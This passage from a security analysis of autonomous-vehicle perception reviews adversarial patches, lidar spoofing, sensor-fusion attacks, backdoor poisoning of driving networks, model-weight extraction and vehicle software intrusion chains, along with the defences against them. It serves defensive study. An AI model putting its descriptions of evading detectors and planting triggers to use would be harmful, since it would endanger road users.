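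The diffusion model also adds delay, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres while the model cleans one picture. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) therefore lists real-time operation among its four criteria for a usable defence, along with adaptability to new threats, interpretability and efficient use of resources. Simulations can hide such a delay. In the *AD$^2$* tests, the simulator waited for the driving system's response before calculating the next twentieth of a second, so even a very slow defence would have finished in time.

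Chen, Wang and colleagues reused altered pictures made before they added the defences, so their results apply to an attacker who does not adapt to them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 11 defences with 13 patch attacks and 94,000 images, and found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. Defences that use randomness or look for properties common to all patches were relatively robust.

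A defence's performance can also vary sharply from one detector to another. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested a patch-removal defence called SAC, which scored 0.996 out of 1 at recognising altered pictures aimed at one detector and 0 for those aimed at another. The paper's own defence inserts random patches into the picture to disrupt the attacker's patch, and its three versions scored between 0.71 and 0.97 in the same two tests.

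Filters have done little for end-to-end planners. Bouzidi and colleagues tested three against their pixel attack, and the reported attack success rate stayed at 100 per cent for every planner. However, any fall in the driving score counted as a success, and the filters did restore part of the score on some planners. On the GTRS family they had little effect and sometimes made the driving worse.

The filter's code must be trustworthy because it can rewrite everything the camera records. A randomised filter also needs random numbers that an attacker cannot predict.

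### Certified robustness to patches

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no patch up to a certain size can defeat it on a given picture, however the attacker designs the patch. *CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. With certified recovery, the classifier gives the same output for every possible patched version of the picture. Certified detection promises less, because the output may change but the system must then raise an alarm. In symbols, it requires

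$$\text{for every } x'\in A(x):\quad g(x')\ne g(x)\;\Rightarrow\; v(x')=\text{alarm}$$

where $x$ is the clean picture, $A(x)$ contains all its patched versions, $g$ is the classifier and $v$ is the alarm function.

Masking is one way to obtain such a guarantee. Suppose the school sign is 60 pixels wide at 20 metres and the attacker's sticker is at most 10 pixels wide. The system classifies the sign 25 times, each time hiding a different square of 20 by 20 pixels. The squares overlap enough that at least one covers the whole sticker, wherever it is. Suppose also that the system classifies the clean sign as "30" whichever square is hidden. An attacker may then make it classify the unmasked picture as "80", but it will still classify the picture with the sticker fully hidden as "30", and this disagreement raises the alarm.

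Knowing the method does not help the attacker, as long as the patch stays within the assumed size. *DetectorGuard* (2021) certifies an object only if no patch at any permitted position can hide it, even a patch designed to defeat the defence. The method requires extra computation, 25 further classifications in the example, and raises false alarms when one of the squares makes a clean sign unreadable. In 2026, Tsai and colleagues still considered certified defences and adversarial training too resource-intensive and too specialised for most real-time driving.

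The size limit is a serious weakness for road signs. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) uses patches covering 2 per cent of the picture in its main test on traffic signs, and larger patches in other tests. If a square sign 60 centimetres wide fills the picture, a 2 per cent patch is a sticker about 8.5 centimetres wide, so the guarantee would not cover the 10-centimetre sticker from the earlier example.

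For a detector, the limit applies to the whole camera picture, and at 20 metres the school sign covers only about 0.17 per cent of a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) assumes a patch covering 1 per cent of the picture, which could hide the entire sign. Nearly half the objects in one of its two test collections were smaller than the patch. No algorithm can recover an object that the patch hides completely, which is one reason *PatchCensor* (2021) favours detection over recovery. *PatchCleanser* (2021) found that certified accuracy depends on the object's size and class.

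The attacker can use a larger sticker or replace the whole sign with a convincing false 80, which has no patch to detect. The guarantee also assumes that the network's weights are the ones the developer certified and that nobody can suppress the alarm.

### Consistency over time

A real pedestrian does not disappear for a tenth of a second or turn into a lorry. Trackers, and the sign memory in some commercial cars, can use this continuity to ignore brief errors. Other systems use it to raise an alarm. PercepGuard, for example, checks whether an object's bounding box moves and changes size in a way that is normal for its class. Its developers reported that it detected 99 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms in 5 per cent of normal cases.

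Those results did not hold against attackers who took the check into account. *FlyTrap* (2025) attacked systems that follow a single target by camera. PercepGuard usually detected the basic attack, but its average detection rate was only 2.8 per cent against a version designed to look consistent. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. That attack shifts boxes slightly instead of making objects appear, vanish or change class, so the movement remains believable.

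*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reported a 98 per cent success rate in detecting false cars. The prototype could run 41 checks a second, but its developers left smaller objects for later work.

Many scene-based attacks produce consistent readings over time because the attacker changes a solid object. If a sticker makes a school sign read 80 in every frame, the readings all agree. Time checks help more against a sign that appears briefly on a billboard, or a sticker that works only at some distances. However, a system that waits for several matching frames also reacts later to a real child stepping into the road.

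An attacker can also design an object to evade detectors that use earlier observations. *AdvMTO* (2026) designs one that hides from detectors combining these observations with camera images and lidar points. Checking new detections against past ones requires accurate timestamps and a record of past detections that nobody can edit. *AdvMTO* cites attacks that disrupt the synchronisation between sensors, which could make correct measurements look inconsistent.

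### Context and plausibility

A context check compares an object with its surroundings or with physical rules. An 80 speed limit sign outside a school is suspicious, as is a stop sign in the middle of a motorway. Nassi and colleagues' phantom detector uses such clues.

Checking measurements against how vehicles can physically move can catch errors that PercepGuard misses. The study of lidar-induced deceptions proposes applying this check to the few measurements that matter most to the attack. For example, if a parked van seems to slide sideways without turning its wheels, the planner can treat the measurement as suspect. The study describes the check as lightweight, with a good balance between effectiveness and overhead.

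Attackers can evade plausibility checks by faking something that suits the context. The patterned car that Ju and colleagues studied imitated an ordinary lane change, and a fake 80 speed-limit sign on a main road breaks no contextual rule. Strict rules can also flag real events as implausible, since people walk on motorways after breakdowns and lorries carry road signs. A system that deletes implausible objects could ignore a real danger, so it is safer to treat implausibility as a reason for caution.

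These checks rely on the stored rules or the model of normal scenes, and on the vehicle's measurements of its own speed and turning. If an attacker falsifies those measurements, a parked van may appear to move.

### Comparison with a map

For the school sign, a map is the most direct check. If the stored limit is 30 and the camera reads 80, the car can reject the reading even if the false sign would fool anyone. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), a study of attacks on sign recognition, proposes high-definition maps for this reason. Signs rarely move, and changing one generally requires official approval, so a map provider can track changes through the authorities' announcements.

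The map is least reliable where signs change. At roadworks, a temporary 30 sign may be correct even though the map gives 80. An attacker can exploit this by imitating a temporary sign or choosing a road where the map is out of date. If the car always takes the lower limit when the sign and map disagree, it will ignore a false 80 outside a school but slow down for a false 30 on a motorway.

A map comparison requires the car to know where it is. Satellite spoofing or an attack on lidar localisation may make the car look up the speed limit for a parallel road. The map must also be genuine. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) calls for protecting the authenticity and integrity of map updates, with each package carrying its provider's identity.

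Some vehicles build a map from their own sensors as they drive, and *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes physical attacks on this process. A map built from a camera's data cannot independently confirm that camera's readings.

### Why several sensors should help

Sensor fusion, which combines measurements from cameras, lidar, radar or other sensors, is the most common defence against attacks on a single sensor. The argument is that a sticker can fool the camera by changing an object's colours, but lidar can still detect the object because it mainly measures shape. The attacker would therefore have to fool every sensor at once.

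Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that as long as one source remains correct, there is always a possible fusion method that relies on it and reaches the right answer. This guarantees only that such a method exists, so the car still needs a way to tell which sensor is right.

Voting shows the difficulty. Suppose each of $n$ sensors can detect an object alone, and the system reports an object if at least $k$ of them do. To hide a real object, an attacker must fool $n-k+1$ sensors. To create a false one, the attacker must fool $k$. The two numbers always add up to $n+1$, so making one attack harder makes the other easier. With three sensors, the options are:

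| Rule for reporting an object | Sensors to fool to hide one | Sensors to fool to create one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor detects it | 3 | 1 |
| At least two detect it | 2 | 2 |
| All three detect it | 1 | 3 |

The claim that the attacker must fool every sensor holds only for the top row, which leaves the car vulnerable to any phantom that deceives one sensor. Fusion helps even less with the school sign, because normally only a camera can read its number. A second camera may help if it sees a sticker from an angle less favourable to the attacker. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds a side camera for this purpose in a simulated study of stop signs. But a camera of the same type running the same network may well make the same mistake.

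Real systems use late or early fusion, and rarely a simple vote among sensors. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system matches the detectors' lists of objects. In early fusion, a network receives data from several sensors together and learns how to combine them. If the network has learned to rely mainly on the camera for some objects, an attacker may need to fool only the camera. *AdvMTO* cites earlier work in which patches visible only to the camera defeated detectors that also used lidar.

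### One object against camera and lidar

Cao and colleagues tested whether one physical object could mislead both the camera and the lidar. They used a computer to alter the shapes of ordinary objects such as traffic cones. A changed shape affects both the camera's pixels and the lidar's points, so the attacker does not need separate, synchronised attacks. The object was meant to go undetected so that the car would hit it.

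The objects were designed with full knowledge of the perception software in Apollo and Autoware, which combined sensor data using fixed rules. On recorded drives, the objects escaped detection in more than 91 per cent of cases. Objects designed for one fusion system also worked on another about 75 per cent of the time.

The physical and simulated tests each covered part of the problem:

| Test | Ordinary object | Altered object |
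|---|---|---|
| Full-size cube, real car, lidar only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Small-scale cone, real camera and lidar | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Detected at 2 of 20 positions |
| Apollo driving at 30 km/h in a simulator | No collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

In the simulator, the camera software and the lidar software each missed the cone in every frame, so no voting rule for combining their results could have detected it. At least for that system, this refutes the assumption that one sensor will always remain reliable.

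The result has narrower implications for today's vehicles because Cao and colleagues ran no full-size test with both sensors and did not attack systems that use a neural network for fusion. The 100 collisions came from one cone on one simulated road, so they show that the effect was repeatable but not that it would occur everywhere.

Cao and colleagues found that median smoothing of the sensor data reduced the attack's success rate to 66 per cent without affecting normal detection. Retraining a different camera network on altered objects reduced it to 69 per cent, and the network still detected every ordinary object. A quicker form of adversarial training reduced it only to 95 per cent. They had not adapted the attack to any of these defences, so an attacker who knew the defence might do better. They suggested adding radar or sensors with different viewpoints, but noted that an object's shape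 can affect radar too.

### Later attacks on fusion

Research since 2021 has not settled how well fusion works as a defence. Khan, Islam and Hasan found only seven attacks on fusion among their 48 studies, and three of the seven manipulated a single sensor. In one example, false lidar points are consistent with the camera image, so comparing the two does not reveal the attack. Researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing it against that attack.

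Khan, Islam and Hasan tested a phantom that appears to two sensors at once by adding a picture of a pedestrian to a recorded camera image and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car further away. They conclude that a fusion system is very likely to accept a false object when its sensors agree on it.

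The experiment is weak evidence that the attack would work on the road, because it changed recorded data and sent no light or radio signal to a sensor. A real attacker would have to align the false camera and lidar signals within about 10 to 50 milliseconds, and filters in car cameras block most infrared light. The published example also includes no run with only the camera or only the lidar deceived. The detector, PointPillars, was originally designed for lidar alone, so the false lidar points might have been enough without the false image.

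Agreement between sensors is useful evidence, but its strength depends on how hard it is to deceive them together. Lidar can show that a pedestrian projected onto the road is not a solid object, but a solid object with a misleading shape may deceive lidar too. Tsai and colleagues similarly distinguish random faults, which an extra sensor helps against, from attacks designed for that type of sensor.

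Fusion also requires trustworthy connections inside the car, because an intruder who controls the lidar's data link can change the lidar data to match false camera data. It also requires each sensor's exact position and the time of each measurement. An error in either could make two correct measurements of the same object seem to describe different objects.

### False alarms and cautious fallbacks

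An attack detector is useful only if the car responds sensibly to its alarms. Tsai and colleagues' detector compares each measurement with a model of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms from harmless things such as a reflection or a person in fancy dress.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one object in a million is an attack, and a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks but also flags 5 per cent of benign objects, the rates reported for PercepGuard. Among a million objects, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms and about one true alarm. An emergency stop after each alarm would make the car unusable, so the fallback has to be mild enough to be acceptable even when most alarms are false.

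Slowing down is often a reasonable compromise. If the car cannot resolve a conflict between speed limits of 30 and 80 km/h at the school, it can drive at 30. Over 100 metres, this takes only about 5 seconds longer than driving at 50, so a false alarm causes little delay. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* proposes a related measure that adjusts braking to the car's speed and its distance from a detected stop sign. This can help when an altered sign delays detection, but not when the car never detects the sign.

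The same caution can be dangerous on a motorway. Cao and colleagues point out that even a successful emergency stop can leave a car to be hit from behind. They also cite a study in which the emergency braking systems in popular cars failed to prevent 60 per cent of crashes, so designers cannot treat these systems as a complete backup for failed perception.

An attacker can also exploit a cautious response. If a car brakes whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can stop it by projecting an image of a pedestrian, even if the lidar correctly detects nothing there. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes posters that resemble an ordinary road surface but make camera-based detectors report objects that do not exist. A car that stops for any camera detection would stop for these, so an attacker could use them to block a road or trap a passenger without causing a collision.

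*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes attacking and defending programs that adapted to each other over several generations of simulated driving. In one match, an attacker published data that triggered the defence's own stand-down, and the match ended in a collision. This attack required access to internal messages, but an attacker outside the system could trigger a fallback by manipulating the scene. Of the 40 matches, 18 reached the goal, 6 ended in collisions and 16 ran out of time. The researchers counted the timeouts as ties, but an attacker who wanted to stop the vehicle might count them as successes.

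Designers can limit this abuse by matching the car's response to the evidence and the road. A car might slow slightly after one odd reading, brake harder if a second sensor confirms an obstacle, and resume once the conflict disappears. Remote staff could help if the car remains stuck. An attacker can still cause delays, but has to keep up the deception to stop the car for long.

Tsai and colleagues go further with a design that transfers control to a verified backup module when the main one seems faulty or compromised. If the backup is a copy of the same network, it will misread the altered sign too, so the backup needs a different model or different sensors. The alarm, the switch between modules and the backup must all be trustworthy. An intruder who controls the switch can keep the car on the module that misreads the sign or force it onto the backup at any time.

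## How far digital interfaces can be assumed to be protected

The controls on a car's digital interfaces determine whether an attacker can tamper with the parts that the car's defences rely on, such as the map, the neural network's weights or the alarm.

### What the main controls cover

Manufacturers mainly use four kinds of control to keep attackers out of a vehicle's software.

| Control | What it does | What it does not cover |
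|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | A computer checks the signature on its software each time it starts | Genuine software with a bug that an attacker exploits after start-up |
| Signed updates | The car installs an update only if it carries the manufacturer's signature | A harmful update that the manufacturer itself has signed |
| Network separation | A gateway passes only permitted messages between the car's internal networks | A flaw in the gateway, or misuse of a permitted message |
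| Authenticated messages | A cryptographic code shows which unit sent a message and that nobody has changed it | A sending unit that the attacker already controls |

Suppose an attacker exploits a bug in the Bluetooth software of the infotainment system, the computer that handles navigation, music and phone calls. Secure boot and signed updates do not prevent this, because the faulty software is the manufacturer's own. The gateway may still confine the attacker to the infotainment system. If the gateway also has a flaw, authenticated messages prevent the attacker from posing as the camera, unless the attacker can take over the unit that holds the camera's key. An outsider therefore usually has to exploit several flaws in sequence to reach the AI.

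Modern cars contain so much software that a manufacturer can hardly claim it has no exploitable defects. AUMOVIO (2025), an automotive supplier, cites a forecast of 650 million lines of code in the average vehicle in 2025, up from 200 million in 2020. At an assumed rate of one defect per 10,000 lines, that would mean about 65,000 defects, although most would be useless to an attacker.

### What the reported flaws show

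BSI analysed 107 reports of vulnerabilities and incidents in the automotive sector from February 2024 to March 2025. According to Silicon Saxony's announcement of the results, *BSI* (2025), most cases required physical access to the component or proximity to the vehicle, for example within Bluetooth or Wi-Fi range. Eighteen reports (17 per cent) described flaws that attackers could also exploit over the internet.

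The need for proximity protects a car from an attacker in another country, but much less from the attacker considered in a scene-only analysis. Someone who stands beside the road to alter a sign may also be within radio range of passing cars.

heise online's *BSI*, a news article about the same analysis, reports that 46 of the 59 cases BSI classified came from security research with a working demonstration. That is 78 per cent of the classified cases but only 43 per cent of all 107. Depending on the 48 unclassified cases, the true share could be anywhere from 43 to 88 per cent.

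BSI considers criminal exploitation rather rare so far. This suggests that criminals have had little reason to attack cars in this way, or that few people noticed when they did. It does not show that the controls would stop them, since the controls failed in every successful demonstration.

The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (30 January 2026), the EU's coordinated risk assessment, also gives a figure of 107, but this counts risks that experts from the member states identified, not reported cases. The experts rated 14 of them as having critical impact and medium likelihood, the highest combination any risk received. One of the 14 is that an attacker changes how the driving system behaves through adversarial techniques, which include altered signs and lidar spoofing. Another is that an attacker breaks into a different part of the vehicle and moves from there to the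 driving computer. The assessment therefore does not support treating either the scene or the software as the only serious route of attack.

The assessment also lists break-ins that reached the driving functions. In 2015, researchers remotely manipulated a car's transmission, steering and brakes, which led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles. In 2023, others used a Bluetooth connection to get through the infotainment system and the security gateway of a Tesla Model 3 and take control of its internal networks. These cases show that an attacker can chain several flaws together and get past a gateway. Neither shows that a current car is vulnerable, because manufacturers can repair such flaws.

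The NIS Cooperation Group found no recorded attacks aimed directly at a vehicle's onboard AI, but added that such an attack would be difficult to prove.

### From infotainment to the driving computer

News reports about a "hacked car" often refer to its infotainment system. In one case described by heise online, researchers combined twelve flaws in a Czech manufacturer's systems to install malware over Bluetooth. An attacker could have tracked the vehicle and recorded conversations, and an estimated 1.4 million vehicles were affected. This was a serious breach of privacy, but the described effects did not extend to perception or driving. In a similar case involving a Japanese manufacturer, however, the attackers could reportedly have controlled functions such as steering.

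The rules of Pwn2Own Automotive, a contest that pays researchers for breaking into vehicle equipment, make the same distinction. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive Returns to Tokyo with Expanded Chargers and More* (2025) calls infotainment the gateway to a car's internal systems, but bases the prize for a Tesla on where the attacker's code finally runs. These are some of the prizes in Zero Day Initiative's rules for January 2026:

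| Where the code runs | Starting point | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Infotainment | USB port in the cabin | $35,000 |
| Gateway | Diagnostic or infotainment network | $100,000 |
| Autopilot computer | Diagnostic or infotainment network | $200,000 |
| Autopilot computer | Fully remote | $400,000 |
| Autopilot computer, with unrestricted control | Fully remote | $500,000 |

The organisers offer $200,000 even to someone who starts from the infotainment network and reaches Autopilot, so they evidently regard that step as difficult. The prizes reflect their judgement of difficulty and importance and do not measure how long an attack would take.

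Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, lists 24 successful entries on the first day. Twelve were against infotainment units from Alpine, Kenwood and Sony, eleven against charging stations, and one against a Tesla. In the Tesla entry, the security company Synacktiv combined two flaws to take over the infotainment system through the USB port. Over the three days, Childs counts 76 previously unknown flaws and $1,047,000 in prizes.

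These results are strong evidence that skilled people can break into infotainment units and chargers. They provide little evidence about the driving computer, because the infotainment units were separate products and the Tesla equipment was on a test bench. A lack of entries against Autopilot would not prove that it was secure either, because contestants choose their targets and a team that had found a way in might have preferred to keep it secret.

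How well a car separates infotainment from perception also depends on its hardware. In some designs, the two run on different computers with a gateway between them. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* notes that other designs put them on the same chip, where the operating system has to keep them apart. A network gateway cannot stop a program already running on the same processor as the perception software.

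### Suppliers and their updates

Signature checks assume that the key holder is trustworthy. The NIS Cooperation Group questions this assumption for some suppliers. In two of its top risks, a hostile state pressures a vehicle manufacturer or a major supplier into hiding malicious hardware, software or settings in its products. Another top risk is a manipulated over-the-air update, which the car receives by radio.

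The manufacturer itself verifies the contents of its updates. If it intends to do harm, its update will have a valid signature and every car will accept it. The assessment concludes that existing measures do not adequately protect against malicious updates.

Manufacturers already have the technical means to interfere with vehicles they have sold. The assessment cites a tractor manufacturer that remotely disabled machines stolen during the war in Ukraine, and a European bus operator that in 2025 found an undisclosed function that would let the manufacturer stop its buses. The NIS Cooperation Group considers abuse unlikely in general, because it would ruin a manufacturer's reputation and have legal consequences, but thinks these deterrents may fail if a government pressures the manufacturer.

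A malicious update can replace the model, the map and the alarms at once. No defence inside the car would then be reliable, although measurements of how the old model reacted to altered signs would still be correct.

### Studying one car to deceive another

Software access can also help an attacker who never breaks into the victim's car. In a study of Tesla's Autopilot published in 2019, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab first gained access to the Autopilot computer in their own car and studied how it recognised lanes. They then placed small stickers on the road, which required no software access, and the car steered towards the oncoming lane.

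An analysis that assumes the attacker knows nothing about the model fails in this case. The weaker assumptions, that the attacker can neither read from nor write to the victim's car, still hold. The results of scene-based tests also remain valid, and the most relevant are from tests that give the attacker full knowledge of the model. Tesla has changed its hardware and software since 2019, so the study provides more support for the method than information about current cars.

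Later work suggests that an attacker may not need a flaw in the software. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* describes an experiment called BarraCUDA, in which researchers recovered neural network weights by measuring electromagnetic emissions from Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for running AI in machines such as robots. The researchers had physical access to the boards, and automotive computers may have better protection. Still, secure boot and signed updates do not prevent this kind of measurement, because it leaves the software unchanged.

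An analyst who rated altering a sign as difficult because the model was secret would have to revise that rating if the model leaked. At the school, such a leak reduced the attacker's score from 28 points to 11.

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Poisoning that teaches a model to react to a chosen trigger, such as BSI's yellow sticky note, is called a backdoor attack. Gupta and Passerone describe poisoning as an optimisation problem with a limited budget, which can be written as

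$$\max_{|\Delta|\le B}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S}\Big[L\big(f_{D\cup\Delta}(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the genuine training data, $\Delta$ contains the attacker's examples, and $B$ is the most examples the attacker can add. The model $f_{D\cup\Delta}$ is trained on both. $L$ is the loss, as before, and $S$ contains the pictures on which the attacker wants errors. For a backdoor, $S$ contains only signs with the trigger, so the attacker may need few examples. Making the model worse on all signs typically requires much broader access to the data. The attacker's examples must also resemble the genuine data closely enough to pass any checks.

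Suppose 50 of 50,000 training pictures are poisoned. A reviewer who checks 1,000 at random will find one poisoned picture on average, but more than a third of the time will find none. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the poisoning either, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

During the attack itself, somebody only has to put the trigger on a sign. They don't read or change anything in the car, so the no-software-access assumption holds as worded. It fails only if the analyst took it to mean that no attacker had influenced the model before delivery.

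The limits of distance, weather and viewing angle also apply to the trigger, because the camera still has to see it. However, an attacker who chooses the trigger before training can make it large and plain, which is easier than finding a sticker that exploits a finished model. If researchers found that a certain sticker fools the delivered model, that result still holds, but they cannot conclude that the model is safe because every sticker they tried had no effect.

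A certified defence such as masking can still hold for a poisoned model if the developer checked the clean image on that model and the trigger is no larger than the certificate allows.

The NIS Cooperation Group lists a state version of this attack among its top risks. A hostile country would alter a driving system during training so that the vehicle behaves dangerously only in certain situations abroad or after a command. The group says this risk would be highly complex to assess.

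### Maps, calibration and the camera link

An attacker might change the stored speed limit at the school from 30 to 80, either in the car or at the map provider. Changing it in the car violates the assumption that the attacker cannot write to internal data. If the attacker changes it at the provider, the car receives a genuine package with a false limit, and its own software may be untouched. Either way, tests of how the camera reads altered signs remain valid, but the car can no longer use the map to correct a false reading.

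Gupta and Passerone count calibration data, which include each sensor's position and direction, among the assets of a vision system. If a camera's stored direction is wrong by one degree, an object 40 metres away appears about 70 centimetres to the side of its true position, which may be enough to make the camera and lidar seem to disagree. The classifier would still read the number on a sign as it did in earlier tests, but checks that compare positions between sensors or against a map would need retesting.

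An attacker who controls the camera link can change images after the camera has recorded them, as in the malware study by Jha and colleagues, so the assumption that the attacker cannot write to the system fails. Printing, rain and distance no longer limit the attack, and the attacker can keep an error consistent from frame to frame. Attacks on individual pixels, which an analysis limited to the physical scene could set aside, become realistic.

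Experiments on how the car reacts to a given perception error remain useful, because the car brakes or drives on in the same way whatever caused the error. Lidar data from a separate, intact link could also contradict a false camera image.

### A program that infers activity from heat

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* compares 13 works, of which 4 involve a physical attacker and 9 involve a software co-tenant. The physical class includes both the Jetson experiment and heat patterns in the scene, so an attacker classed as physical may be able to learn a model's weights.

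The software co-tenant is an unprivileged program on the same processor as the perception software. It could be part of the infotainment system or the software that fetches updates. Running a neural network uses power and warms the chip, which adjusts its speed to avoid overheating. The program reads the changes in temperature, power and speed and infers which network is running by comparing them with recordings of known networks.

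The survey tested this on a workstation running eight kinds of computing task, including image-recognition networks. A classifier identified the task correctly in 95.8 per cent of cases, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Hiding the graphics processor's power readings lowered the classifier's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) only from 0.958 to 0.842. Blocking one kind of reading is therefore not enough, because the others reveal much of the same information.

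In another test with only four networks, the score was 0.958 when each ran alone but fell to 0.582 when another program was using the graphics processor. Cars usually run several programs at once, so the attack may work less well in one. No study in the survey had tested it on a production vehicle. Recognising a known network is also much easier than copying an unknown one.

The assumption that the attacker cannot read from the vehicle does not hold. A program that only reads from the vehicle cannot change the model or the pictures, so tests of scene-based attacks and defences remain valid. It may mainly help the attacker choose a substitute model, since attacks transfer best between models that share components. An analyst who counted on poor transfer would then have to reconsider how easy the attack is.

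The two paths need separate protection, because a better thermal camera still leaves the chip's temperature readable by other programs, and restricting access to those readings does not help the camera recognise a false heat source. The manufacturer also can't switch off temperature management, because the chip needs it to avoid damage.

| Case | Which reading of the assumption fails | What survives from a scene-only analysis |
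|---|---|---|
| Model studied on the attacker's own car | The attacker knows nothing about the model | All test results, especially those with full knowledge |
| Weights extracted from hardware | The attacker knows nothing about the model | The same, but not ratings that rely on secrecy |
| Poisoned training data | Nobody hostile influenced the model before delivery | Attacks found on the delivered model, and certificates checked on it |
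| Tampered map or calibration | The attacker cannot change stored data, or its source | Tests of how the camera reads signs |
| Compromised camera link | The attacker cannot write to the system | How the car reacts to a given error, and checks by intact sensors |
| Program that observes heat | The attacker cannot read from the vehicle | Tests of scene-based attacks and defences |
| Malicious update from a supplier | All readings | Only results for the model as it was before the update |

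### Why separate analyses still make sense

Despite the failures above, it can still be reasonable to assume that an attacker has no software access. Someone who understands camera images may know little about network gateways, and analysing scene changes and intrusions together soon becomes unmanageable. With 20 changes to the scene and 15 kinds of intrusion, separate analyses cover 35 cases, while a joint analysis must cover 300 pairs.

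Most of those pairs need no further work, because a pair matters only if the intrusion changes something the scene analysis relies on. An intruder who can only change the radio station, for example, does not affect the result for an altered sign. Analysts can therefore list the assumptions behind the scene analysis, such as that the stored speed limit is authentic, and use the software analysis to check whether the car's controls ensure them. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

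Simply placing the two reports side by side is not enough. Suppose the car at the school takes the lower limit whenever the map and camera disagree:

| | Map says 30 | Attacker changes the map to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign says 30 | Car drives at 30 | Car drives at 30 |
| Attacker makes the sign read 80 | Car drives at 30 | Car drives at 80 |

The scene analysis covers an altered sign, and the software analysis covers an altered map. Each change is harmless on its own because the vehicle can use the unaltered source to correct the altered one. Neither analysis covers an attacker who changes both the sign and the map.

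Multiplying probabilities can hide the same problem. If the map is wrong by accident at one sign in a thousand, it will normally correct a false sign 999 times in a thousand. But an attacker who can edit the map will change the entry for the school rather than a random one, and the map will then no longer correct the false sign there.

### Keeping the assumptions valid

To combine the analyses, a manufacturer first has to write down its assumptions precisely enough to test. "The digital interfaces are secure" is too vague, whereas "A program in the infotainment system cannot change the camera's images" can be checked against evidence because it specifies an attacker, an action and an asset.

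Each assumption also needs a person or team responsible for that evidence. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German cybersecurity research institute, warns that risks often go unnoticed when car companies divide their work between engineering, production and back-end services, and that the resulting risk assessments are hard to compare. In the sign and map example, the perception team and the map team could each believe that the other provided the protection.

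A register for the school sign might look like this:

| Assumption | Possible owner | Evidence | Reason for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the map provider can change a stored limit | Map team | Signature checks and the provider's access records | A flaw in the update process or the provider's systems |
| Infotainment programs cannot alter camera pictures | Network security team | Attempts to break through the gateway | A flaw in infotainment, the gateway or shared software |
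| Other programs cannot tell which model is running | Computer platform team | A list of the readings each program may access | A new program on the chip, or a new way to use the readings |
| No attacker has influenced the training data | Perception team | Records of where pictures and labels came from | A new data supplier, or retraining |
| Stored camera positions are correct | Production and service teams | Calibration measurements | A repair, or a flaw in the diagnostic tools |

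*Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* recommends recording who may access each reading, how often and in how much detail. It also suggests giving less trusted programs delayed or less precise values, while the functions that protect the chip still receive the exact ones.

When somebody reports a vulnerability, the owner has to find out which assumptions it affects. Suppose the infotainment system's Bluetooth software has a flaw. If the attacker cannot get beyond infotainment, the map and camera images may still be safe, but the attacker might be able to observe the chip. If the flaw also lets the attacker through the gateway, the manufacturer should reassess every scene-based attack whose rating depends on the map, a second sensor or an alarm.

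A software update can close the flaw, but the higher rating should stay until enough cars have installed it. Even then, an attacker may have already copied the old model, and an attack designed on that copy may still work if the new model is similar. The manufacturer therefore has to re-establish the assumption that attackers lack software access separately from the assumption that they don't know the model.

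Cars stay on the road for many years, and somebody has to pay to keep their software secure. According to an entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister, the car industry association VDA considers it practically impossible to run cybersecurity management until the end of a vehicle type's life, as the rules currently require. The VDA wants manufacturers to be able to end active support on a set date and only monitor threats after that. The industry would save money under this proposal, but old software is difficult to maintain. If such a date is introduced, a flaw found afterwards might never be fixed, and the manufacturer would have to reassess the risk from an altered sign without relying on any map, sensor link or alarm that the flaw exposes.
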